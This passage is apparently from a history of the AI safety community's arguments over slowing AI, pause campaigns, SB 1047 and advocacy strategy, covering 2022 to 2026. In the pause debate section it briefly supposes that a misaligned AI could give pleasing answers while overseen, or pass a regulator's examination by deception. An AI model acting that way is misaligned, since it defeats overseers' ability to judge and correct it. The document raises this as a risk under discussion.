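Other people sought jobs as government advisers, hoping to be useful once AI became a political issue. This approach suited effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that effective altruists had a long history of working with companies and regulators but were less confident about running protests, advertisements and campaigns.

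### Reasons for staying out of politics

Much of the evidence for why researchers avoided campaigning comes from Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which collected their objections in order to answer them.

Many thought that slowing AI was impossible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that when somebody proposes cutting funds for a risky field, scientists reply that if a technology is feasible, someone will develop it anyway. He apparently didn't accept the argument in that form, but it remained common. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of it in 2022, writing that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to as well, so restraint by the leaders would only postpone the problem.

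Some doubted that a slowdown would be good. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, like Bostrom before him, argued that getting advanced AI sooner might reduce the total risk of catastrophe. Others feared that a campaign in the United States would mostly slow American developers, mainly the ones that cared about safety, and let someone less careful win the race to build the most powerful systems.

Researchers also expected legislators to write bad rules, since they could hardly regulate a technology that nobody yet understood. Participants in the Oxford workshop behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had worried about this too. In one online discussion, an alignment researcher said that he and his colleagues had no idea how the alignment problem should inform present policy, which left them with little to campaign for.

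Alignment researchers also valued the trust of their colleagues in machine learning. One of them, Steven Byrnes, thought attempts to slow research through regulation would fail because people like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He expected them to make AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

AI safety researchers and AI developers were unusually close. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest developers. This closeness gave safety researchers some influence over developers, but it also gave them personal reasons not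 to oppose the developers, and financial reasons if they worked for one.

Fear of partisan division is harder to find in the early texts, perhaps because AI risk was too obscure for political parties to disagree about. This fear became explicit once people started campaigning. Holly Elmore, who began organising protests for a pause in 2023, thought the biggest danger of her approach was that a politician such as Donald Trump would adopt the slogan and his opponents would then reject it.

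Grace says she knew only one part of a large community, so her list is better evidence of which arguments people used than of how many believed them. She also suspected less flattering motives: some people hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, some found the research too interesting to oppose, and many disliked conflict.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Grace's essay on slowing down AI appeared on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. AI Impacts (2022), the research group that published it, said it addressed "18 or so reasons" for dismissing the idea. By slowing down AI, Grace meant reducing the general speed of progress, moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there was good reason to think them safe.

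She complained that people who had spent years trying to design a superintelligence of perfect goodness, an extraordinarily ambitious project, dismissed political coordination as too ambitious after hardly thinking about it.

Grace's first argument was that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have restricted genetically modified food, nuclear power and human cloning. Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think.

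These examples show that slowing a technology is possible, but some are poor comparisons for AI. Few people want to clone humans, while companies and governments want AI very much. Judging by Sandberg's survey, that demand would make a ban harder, but the large, visible infrastructure needed to train the biggest models would make one easier.

Grace thought "slowing down AI" made people imagine terrorism or an impossible world treaty, so she listed more ordinary methods. People could persuade researchers and investors to move to other projects, agree in advance on the conditions under which laboratories would stop, or restrict the supply of computer chips. Laboratories could also publish less of what helps their competitors. The debate over publication was therefore already partly about slowing AI, although researchers usually described it as a debate about avoiding harm.

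She then argued that people can coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because everyone knows it would be bad for them, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. If AI endangered the people who built it, spreading accurate information might stop most of them, and local laws and social disapproval might stop others. But this depends on developers agreeing about the danger. The choice is much harder for a developer who sees a 5% chance of disaster and an enormous profit.

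#### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace used a simple game to examine that choice. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's entire wealth of 10 units. She then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. The table gives one player's average result.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
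|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (an ordinary arms race) | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building, no matter what its rival does. If disaster is certain, each side does better by not building. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each side does better by matching its rival, so two sides that trust each other can both hold back.

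The same payoffs show where the game changes. If the chance of disaster is $p$, building alone yields

$$9(1-p) - 11p = 9 - 20p,$$

which is worse than nothing when $p$ is above 45%. If your rival is building anyway, joining in yields $-1-10p$ and holding back yields −10, so joining in is better until $p$ reaches 90%.

Grace says that she made these numbers up and that extinction would be a loss of far more than 10 units. If the loss is 100, a developer should hold back at any risk above about 8%, provided that its rival does too. If the rival is already building, the threshold stays at 90%, because in this game the rival has already created the danger and a second developer adds nothing to it. In reality, a second developer probably would add to it, since competition encourages both to hurry. The game is therefore a weaker argument for holding back alone than for finding out what the rival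 intends and making an agreement that both can check.

She also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, an unaligned system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival ignores safety, and half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival. Your best strategy is still to spend everything on safety and let the rival win, because a half-safe system built by the rival is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. This result depends on the rival learning of your safety research and using it, which is one of the main arguments for publishing it.

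#### Friends, voters and regulators

Alexander and others had described campaigning against fast progress as betraying, or "defecting" against, friends who worked on capabilities. Grace thought this misused a moral word. Grace argued that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and in surveys the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5% to 10%. Developers might punish safety researchers for speaking up, but that practical risk doesn't make speaking up disloyal, and people outside the safety community could do the campaigning.

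She made a similar point about countries. If the United States would accept limits on AI but feared that China would go ahead, China was in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown. Someone with a good argument could try making it in China too.

Grace didn't think the public would be hard to convince. She had discussed AI risk with taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, and several were already worried. These conversations are weak evidence, since a driver has little reason to disagree with a passenger, but polls taken after the 2023 pause letter were consistent with her guess. She also thought that persuading just the ten most important laboratory leaders might slow progress considerably.

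Others objected that a huge effort might gain only a year or two. Grace replied that a year of delay gives eight billion people another year each, and that only a tiny part of that time has to go into useful work. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when people realised Covid was spreading.

She was also not worried about regulators' ignorance, because obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than improving it. This is probably true of AI as a whole, but alignment researchers care about which activities are obstructed. A clumsy rule could slow safety research or burden careful companies more than reckless ones, and opponents of a pause soon made this objection.

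Grace was least certain about arguments for going fast now. Steady progress might be safer than a sudden jump, and a developer that can delay only for a limited time might do better to wait until it has more advanced models to study before slowing down. Safety researchers might also learn useful skills or gain influence by working on capabilities. She thought most of these arguments could turn out right or wrong, but she doubted the one about influence because an uncontrollable system would be dangerous no matter who switched it on.

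Grace ended her essay with a tentative yes to slowing AI down and claimed more firmly that the idea deserved serious thought. One reviewer later recalled a large shift in strategy around the time the essay appeared, with many more people trying to slow AI. ChatGPT had just made AI familiar to the public, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was due to Grace. The reviewer agreed with most of her arguments but was disappointed that campaigners then tried to win allies with complaints about jobs, copyright and disinformation, which would also count against many other technologies.

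### The pause letter, the *Time* article and the extinction statement

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023).

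No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

Many of the signatories didn't want exactly what the letter requested. When effective altruists organised a debate on pausing AI that autumn, they couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although several participants had signed the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the demand was a compromise, and people signed to show support for something stronger or more specific. Most of them thought companies would need over six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so the pause might not delay anything.

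The letter was more successful as publicity. In a YouGov poll the following week, 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, and a replication by another group found 51%. These answers don't show how much people cared or what they would give up for a pause, but they were evidence against the belief that only a small intellectual elite could take AI risk seriously.

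Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for *Time* that month, he demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that states should use force if necessary to uphold the agreement, as they might with other treaties, not that individuals should attack anyone. The sentence still gave opponents of a pause an easy example of where such a policy could lead. It was also a marked change for Yudkowsky, who had earlier worried that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories.

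In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it along with many academics. They could sign it because it didn't mention a pause, a law or any other remedy. The statement made it respectable to discuss extinction. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a later forum post, contrasts this wide agreement with a growing split between people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, and safely, and people who don't want anyone to race towards it.

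### Researchers on present harms

Some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers who were already trying to reduce AI's harms in areas such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They argued that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored what the industry was doing to people now.

Bristow and colleagues describe the complaints of each side, using "Ethics" and "Alignment" as names for two stereotypes that they don't endorse. Critics from the Ethics side thought that Alignment researchers exaggerated what AI could do, assigned probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and never explained clearly how the catastrophes would happen. They also saw these researchers as a homogeneous group, largely highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who were unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else did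 too. They argued that talk of extinction attracted money and political attention that should have gone to people already harmed by AI, and that it helped AI companies recruit.

Alignment researchers answered that their critics dismissed future dangers without sound arguments, often by calling concern about them hype, fearmongering or a religion. They argued that fixing only AI's present faults would be futile if AI became uncontrollable. They also denied that work on present faults and work on future dangers compete for a fixed amount of money and attention.

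The criticism of the group's composition is more relevant to its policy work than to its predictions, because people who advise governments help decide whose problems come first. It doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. Some critics made this complaint about the quiet advisers in particular, saying that people sympathetic to Alignment had obtained influential positions, had serious conflicts of interest, and were shaping legislation to suit a narrow group. Working privately protected alignment researchers from public controversy, but it could look to outsiders like an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

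Bristow and colleagues think the main factual disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control, while Ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in their values. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

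AI ethics and AI alignment researchers also come from different academic cultures and have often had little contact. Ethics grew out of studies of algorithmic fairness and how science and society affect each other. Alignment has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control, but Bristow and colleagues describe its present members largely as an "epistemic community", a group that shares beliefs, methods and a purpose, in this case preventing existential risk. This helps explain why an argument that seemed obvious on an alignment forum could look unsupported or self-serving elsewhere.

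Still, neither group trusts companies to regulate themselves, and both blame competition and weak accountability for many harms. They also support some of the same policies. A law that made developers test their models and take responsibility for any damage would help with both bias and loss of control. The two groups would find it harder to unite around a pause on models larger than GPT-4, because it would leave existing systems in use.

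Bristow and colleagues borrow a warning from research on political conflict. When people split into two camps, each finds it easier to stereotype the other, and fewer people hold a mixture of views that would let them explain one camp to the other. This made both climate change and Covid harder to deal with. Bristow and colleagues argue for cooperation but don't measure how divided the field is. They also note that many researchers fit neither stereotype, so some of the apparent conflict may have come from the most visible participants.

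### The autumn debate over whether a pause would backfire

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a week of essays about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI could be dangerous. They broadly agreed that an effective pause would ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, monitor high-performance chips, and restrict exports to countries that refused to take part. They disagreed about whether such a pause was possible and whether it would help. Astral Codex Ten sorts their views into five positions.

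| Position | What it involves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Stop for six months or somewhat longer | Chips keep improving, and careful companies lose their lead |
| Surgical pause | Stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as the leader can stay ahead | Nobody may recognise the moment or know the size of the lead |
| Regulatory pause | Stop until an agency can examine new frontier models | A deceptive model might pass the examination |
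| Total stop | Stop for as long as possible, perhaps decades | Better chips and algorithms eventually put training within anyone's reach |
| No pause | Continue at the current rate | Alignment research has to keep up |

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that alignment research needs advanced models to experiment on, and that theorising without them had led the field into dead ends. Developers had also made language models behave fairly well, which she took as a sign that alignment was progressing. She expected a pause to slow this work. Regulators might also require approval for safety research in case it advanced capabilities, so the alignment community's own worries about publication could become a legal obstacle to alignment research.

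She also expected a pause to move AI development to less careful people. Companies could secretly rent computers in countries that hadn't joined, and the researchers who cared least about safety could work remotely for laboratories there. As those countries caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow, and the decision would probably depend more on a culture war than on the state of safety research.

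The end of the pause might be especially dangerous because of what participants called a compute overhang. If chips kept improving while nobody trained larger models, companies could make several years' progress in one jump when the ban ended. Researchers would then have much less time to find and correct problems than if the progress had been gradual.

Supporters of a pause answered that Belrose was attacking a kind of pause they didn't want. One commenter on her essay called it "a giant straw man", because she treated the pause as a temporary measure by a few countries, while its advocates saw it as a step towards international regulation. Belrose couldn't see the difference. Her objections apply to any agreement that important countries refuse to join, but they are much weaker against one that includes every country able to train frontier models.

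Others weren't reassured by the good behaviour of language models. A system whose goals differed from its developers' might learn to tell them what they liked to hear for as long as they had power over it. In that case, more years of polite answers would reveal little about what it would do once they lost that power.

The strongest argument for a pause was that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it, because nobody may be able to correct the first serious mistake. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post, supports the premise, though it expresses reservations about campaigning for an immediate pause. It warns that models only modestly larger than those of 2023 could pose catastrophic risks, that security against theft wasn't good enough, and that improving it would take time. Elmore added that a ban would be harder to enforce later, because at the time one company,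 Nvidia, made most of the necessary chips and only a few developers could afford to train frontier models. Since nobody knew exactly when AI would become dangerous or how long it would take to win political support, she thought waiting for the perfect moment was reckless.

Regulation also tends to fail by preventing too much. American regulators have kept nuclear accidents rare, but the industry built very few new plants for decades. (Alexander, who uses this example, writes that the country has had no major accident since 1975, overlooking the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.) This would be a terrible way to regulate a harmless technology, but someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could reasonably accept it.

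Matthew Barnett worried that a pause could become permanent, as supposedly temporary bans sometimes do. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Alexander guessed that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without it, civilisation had a more than 50% chance of collapsing or heading for collapse within a century. He therefore wanted AI development to continue, with short, carefully designed pauses, and feared a permanent ban.

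Participants also disagreed about historical precedents. One argued that countries wouldn't give up a decisive technology, citing the spread of nuclear weapons. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, pointed to arms-control treaties and to successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, since people who opposed a pause generally expected alignment to go well. If he was right, better evidence about alignment should reduce the disagreement, though that evidence would be hard to get from a system that could deceive its examiners.

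### The effect of campaigning on researchers

Some participants worried less about the policy than about the effects of campaigning for it. One argued that public pressure would lead laboratories to spend their effort on looking safe to voters, even where other measures would reduce the risk more.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and was giving his personal views, described two possible futures for the alignment community. In the first, it becomes the place where the best young machine-learning researchers go to discuss how models work, and when the public demands regulation, many competent people are ready to write and enforce it. In the second, it comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but alienates experts, exaggerates the dangers of existing models to win support, and blocks useful alignment research because of its side effects, as some environmentalists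 have blocked nuclear power. Ngo worried that calls for a pause could lead to the second future. He wanted campaigners to look for ways to avoid this, but didn't ask them to stop campaigning.

Ngo's evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, someone had called a friend of his "worse than Hitler" for doing machine-learning research. A critic pointed out that the opposite case was just as easy to make. A purely technical community might make interesting progress too slowly to matter, while a mass movement might win new laws and billions of dollars for safety. Another reader thought Ngo had misunderstood why people wanted a pause. In this reader's view, those people now expected powerful AI much sooner and doubted that researchers would solve alignment in time, though they didn't think it was hopeless.

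Ngo was probably right that a movement's culture affects who joins it and which research they respect. But staying close to companies can also damage a community's judgement, because its members may come to rely on access, jobs and friendships that they would lose by criticising a laboratory. His comparison leaves out this risk, which campaigners feared most.

*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation that also included jacobjacob, took up the same disagreement in more personal terms. Elmore had a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked at a think tank, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had attended her protest at Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023, which opposed the company's release of model weights. His sign read "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure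 what else he could fully endorse in so few words.

Miles had come to think that a pause would be better than no pause, but he wasn't convinced that demanding one would help. It felt almost dishonest to call loudly for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse. He thought that people have few chances to test their theories in politics, and that actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. He also thought that inventions usually bring about more change than activism does, and that reliable birth control did more for women than campaigning, just as cheap clean energy will do more for the climate.

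Elmore replied that a slogan can be true without being precise. She said people who hear "Pause AI" learn that the technology is dangerous and that they can support a solution, and experts and legislators can work out the details. She accepted that technology often matters more than advocacy, but thought the question was whether advocacy could gain enough time for the technical work. Her background in biology, where an experiment can fail sixty times and then suddenly succeed, made her doubt that alignment would be the easier problem.

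Miles compared careful reasoning to making computer chips in a clean room, where the smallest particle can ruin the product, and politics to mud wrestling. People who argue to win may state a claim more confidently than they believe it, then forget why they did so and start to believe the stronger version. Elmore thought people could switch between the two kinds of communication and her colleagues were too afraid of contamination. She also objected to the suggestion that campaigning was an easy temptation, since she had found it unpleasant and lonely.

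Her own experience partly supports his concern about lost nuance. She had thought the Meta protest's message was simple, but many people misunderstood it, and some even implied it was racist towards foreign developers. Campaigners can't control how others interpret them, however careful their own beliefs are. Staying silent has a similar problem, though, because AI companies will still tell the public what to think about AI.

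By the end, Miles had moved towards the view that self-described rationalists were being irrational in their reluctance to consider advocacy, although he still didn't want to do it himself. Elmore thought the biggest remaining obstacle was people's fear that protests would displease the laboratories and so hurt their careers. She didn't know how justified this fear was, and suspected people overestimated the risk because it gave them a convenient reason not to change their minds.

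## Research or campaigning: the dispute over policy work, 2023 to 2026

MIRI gave up outreach in 2018 to concentrate on research, but reversed its priorities about five years later. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably come ahead of research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they wouldn't agree to that yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

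Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope in alignment research and gained a little in policy work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and alignment research seemed far behind. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. Meanwhile, the public had paid attention to warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was *Time*'s most visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was worse.

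This was weak evidence that governments would act, because a senator can ask about doomsday without committing himself to anything. One of Bourgon's colleagues dissented in the announcement. He expected little regulation within three years and thought MIRI would do more good with technical work that supported safety standards and persuaded scientific advisers and laboratory leaders. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

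MIRI went ahead with policy work. In 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team, which had worked on the mathematical theory of AI systems, and built up a group to study how governments could enforce a halt. MIRI wrote in its position statement, *The Problem*, that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025. MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement that November. MIRI's staff also talked to legislators, but they left much of the advocacy to other organisations because the law limits lobbying by charities.

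### California's SB 1047

Alignment researchers had already been through a legislative fight by then. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action.

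The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over \$100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least \$500 million in damage. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke the rules.

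Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with prominent AI researchers such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

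Some of the attacks were misleading. Opponents told start-up founders that they could go to prison for failing to predict how someone would misuse a model. Early versions did require developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, and Wiener removed the criminal penalty in August. Critics also warned that the bill would ruin small companies, although very few small companies can spend \$100 million training a model.

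The objection about open weights was more serious. A developer can't switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and might stop publishing weights if it had to answer for how others used them. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who spent over \$10 million adapting a model responsible for the result. These changes reduced the problem, but a cautious company could still have decided that publishing wasn't worth the legal risk.

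Opponents also questioned the sponsors' motives. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools, so critics accused him of writing a law that would bring him customers. He gave up his stake. The accusation could be effective even if the bill was well written, and a researcher who had only published papers would probably never have faced it.

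The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Taken literally, his objections support a broader law, which the companies wanted even less. Newsom also had political reasons to reject the bill, because Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress had opposed it.

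He then asked a group of academics, including Li, to advise on a replacement. Exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audits. Alignment researchers got a much weaker law than they had asked for, but it was one of the first in the country aimed at catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed another in 2025, written by state assemblyman Alex Bores. Industry allies tried to get Congress to restrict such laws, but according to NOTUS, a Washington news site, bipartisan opposition blocked their efforts twice that year.

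### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, argued in seven forum posts that the community was wasting most of its people. From the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on American AI governance, he counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He counted people who split their time as fractions, and left out technical alignment researchers, government employees and his own ten staff. His staff expected to lose their jobs because most of the large AI safety donors had refused to fund the group.

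That refusal gave him an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also kept the list of names private, because some organisations didn't want to be publicly associated with AI safety, so readers could not check his classifications without asking him. But he considered the main objection to the count, that researchers do some advocacy too. If each of 200 researchers spends 10% of their time on advocacy, half as effectively as a professional, they add the equivalent of ten advocates and leave the equivalent of 180 researchers, so researchers still outnumber advocates by almost three to one.

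He mainly argued that ignorance isn't what stops governments from acting. The head of an AI company gets much of the profit and glory from releasing a model early but bears little of the harm if it goes wrong. Car makers once left out seat belts for much the same reason. More papers don't change those incentives, but a law that makes the company answer to an auditor, insurer or regulator might.

He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but a crew of two shouldn't spare anyone for surveying. The comparison can be written as a simple model. Suppose there are $A$ advocates and $R$ researchers, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction $r$. The total effect is

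$$A(1 + rR).$$

One more advocate adds $1 + rR$, while one more researcher adds $rA$. The researcher adds more only if $r(A - R)$ is greater than 1, which is impossible when researchers outnumber advocates, no matter how useful their research is.

This argument is strong if research only makes advocates more efficient, but research can also show that a policy would do harm, in which case each additional advocate makes matters worse. In 2023, people who took the danger equally seriously disagreed about whether a pause would help or backfire. The author thought the field had moved past this uncertainty, at least for modest measures such as compulsory audits. In 2021 an official at Open Philanthropy had described the field as unsure even whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but by 2023 he or she tentatively supported some policies. The author thought "tentatively" was far too weak by 2025.

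He estimated that his group's proposed law would cost companies about \$1 billion a year and the government \$60 million. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, valued at \$1 million each, which comes to \$1 trillion. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1% is an assumption, and an equally small chance that the law increases the risk would cancel the benefit. The calculation shows that compliance costs are a poor reason to reject a law that works, but it doesn't show that this law would work.

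Other readers doubted that more advocates would achieve much. One pointed out that safety groups could hardly expect to outlobby AI companies that could raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and that companies would adopt a cheap solution to alignment without any law. He wanted to fund both technical research and advocacy with diminishing returns in mind, especially since good researchers often make poor lobbyists. The author replied that he objected only to the balance between governance research and advocacy, not to technical research. That answers the point about technical research but not the one about diminishing returns, and the fifth advocate to visit a senator's office in a month will probably change less than the first.

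Advocates also depend on research for credibility. When MIRI announced its change of strategy, one reader asked why it published its main arguments as forum posts, when officials would give more weight to peer-reviewed papers. Others answered that journals are very slow and that forum posts reach policymakers surprisingly often. The first reader thought that reaching policymakers was no advantage if the posts were wrong.

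### Whether safety researchers should take a public stance

Most alignment researchers will never be lobbyists, but they can still say in public what they think governments should do. In 2025 two writers on LessWrong argued that people who work at AI companies but would prefer an international ban on superintelligence have a duty to say so. The writers said these people could keep their jobs, as long as they made clear that they saw making the race a little safer as second best to a ban.

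The argument relies on what game theorists call the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, so each will settle for a rabbit unless he knows the others want the stag too. If nobody at the laboratories asks for a halt, governments may conclude that the experts don't want one, and each researcher may conclude that colleagues would never support it. Soares said several elected officials had noticed that the companies had not asked for a general halt. The two writers also thought a public commitment would protect researchers from gradually adopting their employer's views. They wanted the community to praise people who spoke out and to be deeply sceptical of people who joined a laboratory and kept quiet.

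A senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the fullest reply. He didn't think a ban was politically feasible, and he expected a public call for one either to pass unnoticed or to annoy people whose decisions he wanted to influence. He thought executives might listen less to the safety staff when it mattered if they came to see them as troublemakers. He would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of laboratory employees signed up. Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

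Soares and the DeepMind researcher agreed on more than their dispute suggests. The researcher accepted that listeners could misjudge his opinions from a podcast, because companies choose who may talk to the media and expect them to be careful, but he thought the risk was worth accepting. Soares thought that if a company withdrew that permission from someone for casually mentioning that a halt would be better, it was using its alignment researchers to make the race look responsible. He suggested that researchers mention it anyway and see what happened.

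Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* provides some evidence about how much companies filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described its review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and the process affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but it fits a comment in the LessWrong discussion by another former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he had been afraid to speak publicly even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at the company.

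Some people thought researchers could speak publicly about AI risk but should not take positions on policy. One said that experts should state clearly that AI could cause a catastrophe but should not call for a global pause, since knowing how a model works doesn't make someone an authority on treaties. A signatory of the 2023 pause letter had come to think it was premature. She expected better evidence of misalignment within a few years, and feared that early demands would use up the political support needed for a later, better-timed pause.

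The proposal to reward people for speaking out drew the sharpest response. Critics predicted that once the community expected such statements, researchers would be pressured to make them whether or not they agreed, and one called the idea a threat. The writers replied that they didn't want anyone to say anything they didn't believe. But a statement is good evidence of what experts think only if they could have said the opposite without losing their friends or jobs. A community that distrusts people for staying silent weakens that evidence, just as a company's press office does. Protecting people who speak out without pressuring others to join them carries less risk.

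### Political parties and unrelated causes

The fear that AI safety would become a partisan issue had some basis by 2025. Advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, which put some of them into an executive order in 2023. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. One LessWrong commenter thought Biden's support had been enough to turn Republicans against ideas they had been neutral about.

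According to the governance series, the damage could be repaired. The Republican staff its author met in Congress weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for Trump to take a position. But he considered the order a mistake, since it would have reduced the risk only slightly and made it harder to pass anything stronger. He advised advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. The commenter replied that Congress had seemed unlikely to act soon and that the order had at least got companies and officials used to safety testing.

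Another argument was over whether alignment researchers should comment on political issues unrelated to AI. One writer imagined an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035, warns Congress, and then spends her evenings posting about zoning reform. He thought people would start to doubt how worried she was. He wanted AI safety advocates to take part in the politics they can't avoid, such as treaties and the licensing of large models, and to keep quiet about housing, immigration and the Middle East. He blamed the polarisation of climate change partly on activists who had also joined other left-wing causes.

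His own account of climate politics weakens this advice somewhat, because he also says that fossil fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars making the subject look left-wing. More disciplined activists might not have prevented that. But staying silent on unrelated subjects sacrifices little and avoids giving opponents an easy excuse.

Others thought advocates had tried too hard to avoid the left. One argued that a stronger suspicion of corporate power would have kept many safety researchers from joining AI companies. He also expected AI to produce a dictatorship before it killed anyone, so he saw the concentration of power as a central safety issue. Another person replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so rejects the premise that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Meanwhile, Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis had expressed serious concern about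 AI.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further and recommends that traditional advocates give up some control of their message. Many voters are angry about jobs, electricity bills or unfairness, and an organiser quoted in the article says this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. A broad coalition has more votes, but it may also want things that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. This became a practical problem once large sums of money arrived.

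### Political money and the 2026 midterms

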